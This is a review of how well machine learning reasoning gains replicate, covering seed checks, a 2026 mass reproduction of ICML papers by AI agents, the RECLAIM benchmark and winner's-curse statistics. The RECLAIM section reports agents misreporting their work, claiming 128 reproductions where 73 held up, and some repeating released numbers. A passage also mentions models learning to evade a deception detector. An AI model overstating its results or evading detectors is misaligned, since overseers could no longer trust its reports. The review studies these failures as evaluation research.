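Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, introduced VEPO, a version of GRPO that gives extra weight to correct answers the model rarely produces. They trained both methods with the same three seeds. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per question, VEPO scored higher than GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the 1.5B distilled model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points on the 7B one. The 95% intervals for the mean gain, each based on three pairs of runs, are about 1.8 to 2.6 points and 1.5 to 2.9 points, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gains.

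The baseline is harder to judge. The 1.5B model scored 77.6% on MATH-500 after training with GRPO and 80.2% with VEPO, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 84.9% for the same model before any reinforcement learning. In their test, it also did better on Minerva and OlympiadBench than either trained version did here, though worse on AIME and AMC'23. Stricter marking or a different test setup could explain these differences. Running more seeds in the same setup would not show whether VEPO's lead would survive in another. Fu and colleagues have not released their code, so an outside team would have to write its own to find out.

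The seed check supported one benefit of QLPO but not another. In *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 answers to each problem and trains on eight of them, selected with a preference for short correct answers and long wrong ones. The table gives averages over three seeds and five benchmarks, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) |
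|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | GRPO | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 9,256 ± 1,076 |
| R1-Distill-7B | QLPO | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 6,753 ± 830 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 2,095 ± 245 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLPO | 43.4 ± 0.6 | 1,071 ± 182 |

The accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are within the noise. The answers were 27% and 49% shorter, differences of more than three standard errors. The method's main aim was shorter answers at equal accuracy, so its central claim held. Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with 16 answers per problem, matching QLPO's sampling budget, but this did not shorten the answers.

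*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports the largest gain that held across seeds. Its method, CompPO, ended training at 61.4% accuracy, against 53.8% for GRPO. All five CompPO runs beat all five GRPO runs, which would happen about once in 252 experiments if the methods were equally good. The lead also appeared at three different learning rates, so a badly tuned baseline is a less likely explanation. The gain was 5.5 points when measured at each run's best point, so about 2 points of the 7.6-point final gap came from GRPO losing accuracy late in training.

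*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), by contrast, reports an advantage of 4 to 6 points with three seeds that disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with five seeds and GRPO instead of REINFORCE. The new interval runs from −9.4 to 6.8 points, so the rerun does not rule out the original gain. Because the algorithm also changed, it is unclear whether the first result was due to chance or was specific to REINFORCE.

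## Mass replication of papers by AI agents, 2026

Retraining is slow for people, who have to install and repair each paper's software and monitor the runs. In 2026, AI agents began doing this on a large scale. An agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. In one summer, agents tried to replicate more than 2,000 machine learning papers. Their results are hard to interpret because when an agent fails to reproduce a published number, either the agent or the paper may be wrong.

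### Nineteen days of open reproductions

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's largest conferences. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited anyone to reproduce the papers accepted that year. Participants picked a paper, had a coding agent try to reproduce it and published a logbook of the attempt. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists prizes totaling $4,000 in the company's computing credit, including $500 for the best falsification.

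Hugging Face promised $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, and the credit was gone after three days. Even Open-RS, the cheapest of the 2025 reinforcement learning projects, had cost about $40 to train, so participants could not repeat that kind of training unless they paid for more computing themselves.

A script created one logbook page for each claim extracted from a paper. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to run their experiments through a tool that recorded the exact command, its output and its running time. They had to attempt a reproduction even if the paper came without code. An agent that could test a claim only at reduced scale had to label the result "toy" and explain what had prevented a full test.

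Agents could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one without the result counting as "toy", unless the model was the paper's own contribution. This is a large concession for reasoning papers. Random rewards had worked on Qwen models but hardly ever on Llama models, so an agent that swapped one for the other would have carried out only a conceptual replication.

An automated judge then ruled on each claim. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers told the judge not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work and rechecked every claimed falsification. Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face published the results in August. His *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

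| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

These totals cover all of machine learning, including pure theory, so they do not give a rate for papers that claim reasoning gains.

A paper can easily get at least one verified claim, because each logbook covered about five. Even if each claim had only a 13% chance of being verified, half of all papers would have at least one verified claim after a single logbook (1 − 0.87<sup>5</sup> = 0.50), and the average paper had three logbooks. More attempts also raise the chance that somebody reports a falsification, so the 23% is not an error rate for the conference either.

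At least 26% of the papers had no claim that was verified, falsified or contested. Many of the inconclusive results were due to missing materials or tests at too small a scale.

### How two logbooks can reach opposite verdicts

The challenge uncovered real errors. Agents found a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that shorter experiments had missed, and a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory. In another paper, padding tokens (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long) had distorted the evaluation. Abid reports that several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But review overturned some of the claimed falsifications.

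A commenter replying to ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, rebuilt the rankings from the public data. The same language model, GLM-5.2, was the judge throughout, yet it had marked 405 claims as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Those claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's figure of 242. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims, and 142 of them, worded exactly the same, were marked as verified for another participant.

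One of the disputed claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values that ended at 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 configurations, and the statement failed. Another participant found that the statement held at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because it assessed each on its own evidence. The falsification has the better support, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement even if it holds in four other cases. But anyone reading only the other logbook would conclude that the claim was sound.

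A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result one, and an inconclusive result none. Participants therefore gained nothing by favouring confirmation over refutation, but they did gain by choosing claims that were quick to check. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks, around 19 a day. They reached a verified or falsified verdict on 99% and 97% of their claims, which suggests that the many inconclusive results elsewhere depended a good deal on who attempted the replication and which papers they chose.

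Some of the quick checks had little to do with replication. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations reports six falsified claims from a paper about relational reasoning in language models, all found in a few seconds by arithmetic on the paper's own numbers. One claim gave a drop in score as 45%, but the paper's data give 26.13 points, or 35.19%. Another gave the wrong number of tasks in a test. These may be real errors, either in the paper or in how its claims were extracted, but ProCreations ran no model and so did not test whether the measurements could be reproduced. Similarly, neonforestmist lists several theorems as verified claims, but checking a theorem, while useful, does not replicate a measured gain.

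### Five questions to an unrelated model

The weakest attempts tested very little of the original paper. *The Obfuscation Atlas* is about training models by reinforcement learning against a deception detector. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave five MATH-500 problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an unrelated commercial model, and did no training. The model solved two. JIghomena called three of the paper's five claims inconclusive and gave the other two a toy verdict. One of those two claims was that weak penalties during training lead models to evade the detector. The only evidence for it was Haiku's accuracy on the five problems and the length of its answers, which averaged 349 words when correct and 160 when incorrect.

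JIghomena tested a paper on processing long texts in much the same way, with ten problems. A third logbook concerned *The Flexibility Trap*, which is listed among the conference's outstanding papers in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). This paper does make a claim about reasoning. Diffusion language models can fill in the words of an answer in any order, and the paper reports that pass@k rises more slowly with extra attempts when they do so than when they write from left to right. JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five problems and did not compare the two ways of generating answers, so the result has no bearing on the claim.

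The three logbooks record accuracies of 40%, 30% and 80% for the same model on MATH-500. The 80% score is four correct answers out of five, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 38% to 96%, so much of the spread could be chance. Faulty marking is also likely, because the much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% on the full test in the 2025 re-evaluation.

To JIghomena's credit, the logbooks label these results as toy or inconclusive. But a paper that received only attempts like these would count as unverified, just like a paper whose method fell short when an agent carefully retrained it.

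### Why a success rate cannot separate weak agents from false claims

Suppose that a share t of all papers make true claims, and that an agent reproduces a true claim with probability q and never confirms a false one. Then

success rate = t × q

share of failures that concern true claims = t(1 − q) / (1 − tq)

Very different combinations of t and q give the same success rate.

| Invented case | True claims | True claims reproduced | Success rate | Failures that concern true claims |
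|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound papers, weak agent | 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| Doubtful papers, strong agent | 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% |

An agent's failure to replicate a result is good evidence against that result only if the agent would probably have succeeded had the result been true. Extra attempts help if they fail for different reasons, but ten agents that fail because they all lack the same file provide no more evidence than one. Interpreting a failure therefore requires knowing how good the agent is or why it failed, and Salunkhe and colleagues examined why agents failed.

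### RECLAIM: one fixed number per paper

RECLAIM is a benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference. Before any agent started, the team chose one published number for each paper and decided how close a replication had to come. They picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, the number was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

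The agent received the paper, anything its authors had released, the target number and a fixed amount of time on H100 processors, up to 96 hours. It had to work out the settings behind the number from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each paper. In the table, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so an agent without them had to train the model itself.

| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced | 95% interval |
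|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 26% to 58% |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) | 15% to 44% |
| Data but no code | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) | 7% to 31% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced only 12% of the papers without code, down from 41%. That drop is larger than chance would explain, but the difference between 41% and 27% could be noise. The four agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. One successful reproduction is enough to support a paper's number, and the best results in the table imply that at least 28 of the 100 papers were reproduced at least once.

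Each target in RECLAIM was a score or another single value, such as SharpZO's 79.42%, not a gain over a baseline. Reaching the published value does not confirm the baseline, so the gain could be zero even when a replication succeeds.

### How the grading worked

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. It worked from the logs and saved outputs and treated the claims in the agent's report as unproven. It traced each number to the command that produced it, compared the experiment with the one in the paper, and could recalculate a score from the saved outputs, but it never reran the experiment. If the agent had copied a number from the paper, the run received a 0.

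The agents' own claims of success were unreliable. Agents claimed 128 reproductions, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the grader confirmed only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer reproductions than the grader confirmed, 19 against 27.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the model's grades. Salunkhe and colleagues express the agreement on which runs counted as reproduced as an F1 score:

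F1 = 2B / ( 2B + M + H )

B is the number of runs that both the model and the person accepted, M the number that only the model accepted, and H the number that only the person accepted. Full agreement gives 1, and the result here was 0.82. If the people also accepted 73 runs, both sides accepted about 60 of the same runs, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The overall rate would then be about right despite many wrong individual verdicts. Only one person judged each run, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed.

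### Most failures were the agents' own

A language model also read the record of each run and assigned it a main outcome.

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Ran the method faithfully but missed the target | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
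| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One confirmed reproduction carries a different label, hence 72 and not 73.)

Of the 327 failures, only the 76 faithful runs that missed the target are direct evidence against a paper. Even these are ambiguous, because Salunkhe and colleagues had no human replication on the same machines for comparison and so could not separate an agent's mistakes from ordinary variation between seeds and hardware. Another 223 runs went wrong before they could test the claim, so they are uninformative about the papers.

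The agents also gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allotted computing time, so more time alone would not have made most of them succeed. The agents did worst on the papers that needed the most computing time. In 48 attempts with an allowance of 96 hours, they used 6.2% of the time available and succeeded once. Reinforcement learning papers often need long training runs, so agents are probably least reliable on many of the reasoning claims that most need checking.

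When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before devoting computing time to it. Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' own program, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs.

Some agent failures were partly caused by problems with the released materials or available software. For seven papers, the released model or its configuration file gave a different setting from the paper, which could lead an agent to measure the wrong thing. Some software had no ready-made version for the processors in the team's machines. MiniMax-M2.7 often got stuck on this problem, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash once built the missing package from source and continued.

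Raff reproduced 63.5% of the 255 papers he tried without using the authors' code, compared with 15% for the agents. Those papers were older and he used a different standard, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a patient person could replicate many of the papers the agents could not.

### Stronger agents, and papers already known to be reproducible

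RECLAIM leaves out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its rates may understate what agents can do. A run cost about $12, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. At those prices, many groups could afford to repeat every attempt several times, which would at least distinguish bad luck from consistent failure.

Agents have been improving at this work. In *PaperBench* (2025), the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 21.0% on replicating ICML papers from scratch. That score gives credit for partial progress, while RECLAIM counts only complete reproductions. By August 2026, Hughes had trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, specifically for replication (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks kept out of its training. A low replication rate from a general-purpose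 agent may therefore reflect a lack of training in replication.

In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers, whereas *RECLAIM*'s best agent missed most of its targets. The important difference is probably who set the targets. In the twelve runs, the agent itself turned each paper's claims into targets. Repeated runs on the same paper divided it into targets differently and varied in how closely they matched the published numbers. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed the targets in advance, so an agent could not choose easier ones.

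Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) measured agents' reliability more directly. They used 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced, so t was close to 1 and any failure could be attributed to the agent. The agents rewrote the papers' statistical analyses. For the three best agents, the estimated effects had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. By the confidence-interval test, up to three in ten results from reproducible papers would have looked like failures to replicate.

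Results also depended on the software around the model, with GPT-5.4 doing better in OpenCode than in two other programs, including OpenAI's own. These figures do not transfer to reasoning papers, which involve training models instead of fitting statistical ones, but the same study design would work there. An agent could first attempt to replicate reasoning results that people have already confirmed. Its success rate on those would show how much weight to give its failures on results that nobody has checked.

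Some replications fail because of problems in the original papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code available, a median of seven per paper. Many were missing code or differences between the described method and the programmed one. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and dismissed 10% as wrong or trivial. An agent that correctly follows an inaccurate description will miss the published number, even though the original gain may be real.

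## How much gains shrink, and how selection inflates them

Researchers usually test several prompts, checkpoints or settings and report the one that scored best. That score is usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over when another team repeats the measurement. This effect, called the winner's curse, can shrink a gain even when nobody has made a mistake.

### The best of ten identical runs

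When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, its average score was 28.7%, and single runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Suppose a team runs this unchanged model ten times and keeps only the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The team's score will therefore look

1.54 × 4.8 ≈ 7.4 points

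better than the model really is.

| Runs tried | Average lead of the best run over the model's true average (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 |

Zhu and colleagues published 64 runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The best run was 12 points above the average, which roughly matches the bell curve's prediction of about 14.

Averaging several runs of each candidate before choosing the best one reduces the inflation but does not remove it. If each of the ten candidates' scores is an average of ten runs, the best score is still about 2.3 points too high.

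Dang and Ngo trained three models, which scored 30.0%, 30.0% and 46.7% on AIME'24, and their abstract reports the highest score, from Open-RS3. If the three had been equally good, choosing the best would typically have inflated the reported score by about 4 points. Open-RS3's score fell by 16 to 17 points in the two re-tests, so choosing among three models explains only about a quarter of the drop.

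### How much of a noisy gain to believe

Candidates usually differ in quality as well as luck, so the best score is partly deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula to separate the two. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains among comparable methods and e the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The reliability of a measured gain is

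r = s² / ( s² + e² )

the share of the variation between measured gains that comes from true differences. The best estimate of a method's true gain is then

μ + r × ( measured gain − μ )

where μ is the average true gain of such methods. If μ is zero, r is also the retention to expect in a replication.

As an example, assume that new training methods truly gain 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A team runs its baseline and its new model once each on AIME'24. Each score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the noise in the difference is 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points, and the reliability is 25 / (25 + 46), or 0.35. If the team measures a gain of 15 points, the best estimate of the true gain is

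3 + 0.35 × ( 15 − 3 ) ≈ 7.2 points

A perfect replication should therefore find about half the reported gain. With ten runs on each side, the reliability rises to 0.84 and the estimate to 13.1 points, a retention of 0.88. (The example ignores luck in the choice of questions, which repeated runs on the same test cannot reveal.)

For a choice among K candidates, Hu and Tang show that the best one's measured gain is too high by

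( 1 − r ) × √( s² + e² ) × κ

on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten). When the candidates are identical, r is zero and the formula gives the 7.4 points calculated above. When true differences are as large as the noise, the best of ten appears to lead the average candidate by 10.4 points, and 5.2 of these are real.

Publishing only improvements adds further bias, even when a team tries a single method. Suppose the method lowers the true score by one standard error. Noise will still make it look like an improvement about 16% of the time. If the team publishes only in those cases, its measured gains will be too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. With one AIME run each for the method and the baseline, one standard error is 6.8 points, so a method that lowers the true score by 6.8 points would have an average published gain of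 3.6 points.

### Prompts chosen on 16 questions

Hu and Tang tested these formulas on systems that rewrite their own prompts. In each round, a Qwen model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The system scores these on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on 600 questions that the system never used for selection. Only one of their three tasks, GSM8K, tests reasoning. The other two, TREC and Banking77, involve sorting short texts into 50 and 77 categories, respectively.

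The main study tested hypotheses written down in advance and repeated each setting with eight seeds. When the system used 16 questions to choose among instructions, its final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On GSM8K, no version of the system truly gained more than 3.1 points. After the first rewrite, most new instructions were worse than the one they were meant to replace, so the system was often choosing among harmful changes.

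The formula predicted the average overstatement well for choices made in the first round. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, it was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The formula was less accurate for individual settings, with errors of up to 6 points. It no longer applied in later rounds, because the system was reusing the questions it had used to choose its current instruction.

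Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that learns from a program's failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. The table compares the gains implied by those validation scores with the gains on the held-out questions.

| Task and starting prompt | Validation questions | Gain on those questions | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, already optimized | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
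| TREC, already optimized | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77, already optimized | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77, already optimized | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| TREC, one sentence | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GSM8K, one sentence | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

On a 16-question test, each question is worth 6.25 points, so an apparent gain of 25 points means four more correct answers. Very little of that gain held up when GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized. When GEPA started from a single sentence on TREC, where there was much more to improve, about half of the apparent gain was real. On GSM8K the model already scored 95%, and GEPA returned a slightly worse prompt that looked like an improvement.

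These results show what happens if someone treats the validation score as the result. They are not a failed replication of GEPA, because GEPA's reported accuracy comes from separate test sets. A reinforcement learning team can easily make the same mistake if it picks the checkpoint with the best AIME score and then reports that score.

Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not improve the final results. Scoring the first and last prompts on only 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, an error as large as many of the gains in question.

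### Leaderboards and tuned prompts

The winner's curse also applies to a whole field when many teams compete on one test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and re-ranked all the entries. Each time, they compared the new leader's score on the drawn tasks with its score on the full set. The average excess, scaled down to account for the smaller sample, estimates how much luck inflates the leader's score.

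The two entries tied for first place had scored 79.2%, and the method lowered this to 78.3%. That drop of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's record during 2025. Thirteen entries were too close to the top to separate.

Across the 14 leaderboards, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest adjustments, 3.07 and 3.86, were for tests with only 50 tasks. The adjustment shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so for an equally close contest on AIME's 30 questions it would be about 4 to 5 points.

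To check the adjustment, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each test's tasks and scored them on the other half. The error in the leader's score averaged 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after. The adjustment corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. Variation between runs, leaked questions and repeated submissions by one team can inflate the top score further.

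In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in tuned prompts. They used two tuning programs to produce shortlists of prompts for eleven open models, at four levels of spending, and tested the prompts on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their method, SIREN, randomly splits the evaluation questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

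The best prompt's score on all the questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning program. Luck explains only part of this gap, because the reference value is an average that gives almost equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. A prompt that scores 40% counts only 1.1 times as much as one that scores 30%, so the best prompt should beat the average even on new questions.

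Another comparison in the same study gives a better estimate. The researchers chose the single best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again over ten random splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score on all the questions. Choosing with only half the questions leads to slightly worse choices, so the effect of luck alone was probably a little smaller. This is much less than Hu and Tang's 13 to 20 points because the researchers made the final choice from a finished shortlist, using a separate pool of questions.

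In 167 of the study's 176 cases, SIREN led to the same conclusion as the reference value about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. Reporting the best prompt's score matched the reference in only 109. But some of SIREN's agreement is built in, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule.

### Problems that an untrained model seems to learn

Selection can also make a baseline look too weak. A model fails some questions only by chance, and it will solve a few of them next time without any training. This matters for the claim that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, because the usual evidence is a list of problems that the trained model solved and the starting model did not.

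*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by testing an unchanged Qwen3-8B model twice. In the first test, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 AIME problems. In the second, it solved seven of them once each, so by the usual measure it had "learned" 28% of the problems it had previously failed to solve. Two kinds of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, produced results between 17% and 36% on the same measure, while repeated tests of the unchanged model produced results between 0% and 36%.

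The researchers then combined eleven tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked each problem separately for a significant change. This check now found no false improvements in held-out tests of the untrained model. Training on answers from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times. Three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two of them.

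This agrees with the 2025 re-tests, in which training on a stronger model's answers gave the steadiest gains. But the methods did not differ significantly on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, so the result does not show that such training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

### Retention, claim by claim

The next table lists the replicated claims whose gains can be compared. "Rerun" means that a second team repeated the original procedure, and "corrected baseline" means that critics kept the trained model's published score but used a better measurement of the untrained model. Where a cell for the distilled models has two figures, the first comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues and the second from Tu and colleagues. The last three columns show the results of the direction, noise and half tests. On AIME, the noise test covers only variation between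 runs.

| Method and test | Kind of replication | Compared with | Reported gain | Replicated gain | Retention | Direction | Noise | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: "Let's think step by step", arithmetic | Conceptual | Same prompt without the sentence | 30.3 | 2.8 | 0.09 | Yes | No | No |
| Prompting: the same sentence, GSM8K, three 2024 models | Conceptual | Bare question | 30.3 | 2.3, 2.3 and 14.1 | 0.08, 0.08 and 0.47 | Yes | Clear for 1 of 3 | No |
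| Prompting: EmotionPrompt | Conceptual | Same prompt without the appeal | 115% (relative) | 1 | n/a | Yes | No | n/a |
| Prompting: Re-Reading, six models | Conceptual | Question given once | 2.7 | 7 to 9 for two models, at most 2 for four | About 3 for two models, below 0.75 for four | At least 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | At least 2 of 6 |
| Sampling: majority vote, GSM8K | Conceptual | One answer | 17.9 | 11.5 | 0.64 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
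| Self-correction, stopping when correct, GSM8K | Rerun | First answer | About 7 | 8.4 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-correction without that help, GSM8K | Rerun | First answer | About 7 | −1.2 | −0.2 | No | No | No |
| Debate, GSM8K | Rerun | One answer | 8.0 | 6.3 | 0.79 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate, GSM8K | Rerun | Vote over three | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | Yes | No | No |
| Debate, GSM8K | Rerun | Vote over nine | None given | −5.2 | n/a | No | No | n/a |
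| RL on a distilled model: Nemotron-Research-1.5B, AIME'24 | Re-evaluation | Distilled model | 19.3 | 14.5 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RL on a distilled model: DeepScaleR, AIME'24 | Re-evaluation | Distilled model | 14.3 | 8.3 and 7.4 | 0.58 and 0.52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RL on a distilled model: STILL-3, AIME'24 | Re-evaluation | Distilled model | 10.5 | 6.0 and 0.3 | 0.57 and 0.03 | Yes | Yes, then no | Yes, then no |
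| RL on a distilled model: Open-RS3, AIME'24 | Re-evaluation | Distilled model | 17.9 | 1.0 and −0.2 | 0.06 and −0.01 | Yes, then no | No | No |
| RL on a base model: correct rewards, MATH-500 | Corrected baseline | Untrained model | 29.1 | 14.2 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes | No, narrowly |
| RL on a base model: random rewards, MATH-500 | Corrected baseline | Untrained model | 21.4 | 6.5 | 0.30 | Yes | Barely | No |
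| RL on a base model: SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero, MATH-500 | Re-evaluation | Untrained model | n/a | 12.2 to 15.1 | n/a | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| SFT: s1.1 and OpenThinker, AIME'25 | Re-evaluation | Instruction-tuned model | n/a | 13.7 and 18.7 | n/a | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Training rule: 19 variants of DPO, GSM8K | Retraining | Plain DPO | Varied | −11.5 to 4.1 | n/a | At least 5 of 19 | No gain, after correction | n/a |

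The mass replications by AI agents are missing because most of them checked a single score or another kind of claim, and many of the failures were due to the agents' own errors. ExpertPrompting is also missing because the original study measured preferences, while the replication measured accuracy.

Retention, the share of a reported gain that survives replication, varies widely even within one type of method. The prompt "Let's think step by step" kept between 8% and 47% of its gain, while Re-Reading exceeded its original gain on two models. Majority voting kept about two thirds of its gain with fewer than a quarter as many answers. Reinforcement learning on distilled models kept between none and three quarters of its gain. On a base model with a fair baseline, training with correct rewards kept about half of its gain, and training with random rewards kept less than a third. Supervised fine-tuning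 produces large, clear gains, but its retention can't be calculated without the developers' own baselines.

Checking only whether an effect is positive can easily make a claim look better supported than it is. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) re-tested a finding by Jin and colleagues that longer chains of thought improve accuracy, using eight benchmarks, four models and two validation procedures. At least one procedure gave a positive result in 25 of 32 cases. But if length made no difference and the procedures were independent, chance would produce about 21 such results, 15 in the 20 cases where both procedures applied and six in the 12 where only one did. Both procedures gave positive results in 12 of the 20 cases where both applied. On GSM8K, the first gave gains of 2.1 to 6.9 points for all four models, while the second gave changes of −1.9 to 2.7 points.

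### How firm the AIME'24 figures are

The retention figures for the distilled models are imprecise because they rest on 30 questions. The variation between runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues published gives a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.96 for DeepScaleR's retention of 0.58. STILL-3's interval runs from 0.11 to 1.03, and Open-RS3's from −0.19 to 0.30. These intervals rule out that Open-RS3 kept half of its reported gain, but DeepScaleR may have kept anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of its own. The intervals treat the reported gain as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

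The reported gain can depend on who reports it. STILL-3's developers gave its AIME'24 score as 39.33%, while Dang and Ngo list it as 32.5%. From the same baseline of 28.8%, those scores give gains of 10.5 and 3.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a gain of 6.0 points, so retention is either 0.57, a large shrinkage, or 1.6, an increase, depending on which reported score is used. Only Open-RS3's retention uses a baseline from its own paper.

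Lucky runs cannot explain all of the shrinkage. DeepScaleR's reported score was an average over 16 attempts per question, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, yet it fell by 6.1 points in the first re-test and 4.6 in the second. Even the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score only about 3 points too high. Differences in prompts, settings or marking probably account for some of the rest.

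A re-test on the same questions can also miss part of the winner's curse. If a team picks a checkpoint because it happens to suit the 30 questions of AIME'24, a second team will find the same high score on those questions, and only new questions would reveal that luck raised it. DeepScaleR passes this check, gaining 8.0 and 6.5 points on AIME'25 in the two re-tests.

In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, the seven AIME'24 scores fell by an average of 5.2 points, with a median of 4.6. Without Open-RS3, the average AIME'24 fall is 3.5 points. Across all 14 scores, the average fall was only 2.2 points, because the seven scores on other tests rose by an average of 0.8. These figures are all changes in scores, not in gains.

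### Why there is no single rate

An overall survival rate would depend mostly on which comparisons it included. Debate passes all three tests against a single answer, passes only the direction test against a vote over three answers, and does worse than a vote over nine. The choice of comparator makes an even larger difference for chain-of-thought prompting. Against the bare question, which tests the effect of asking for steps, retention on GSM8K was 0.08 for two of the 2024 models. Sprague and colleagues tested the effect of the steps themselves by comparing against models forced to answer immediately. The largest gain in that comparison was 66.9 points, a retention of 2.2.

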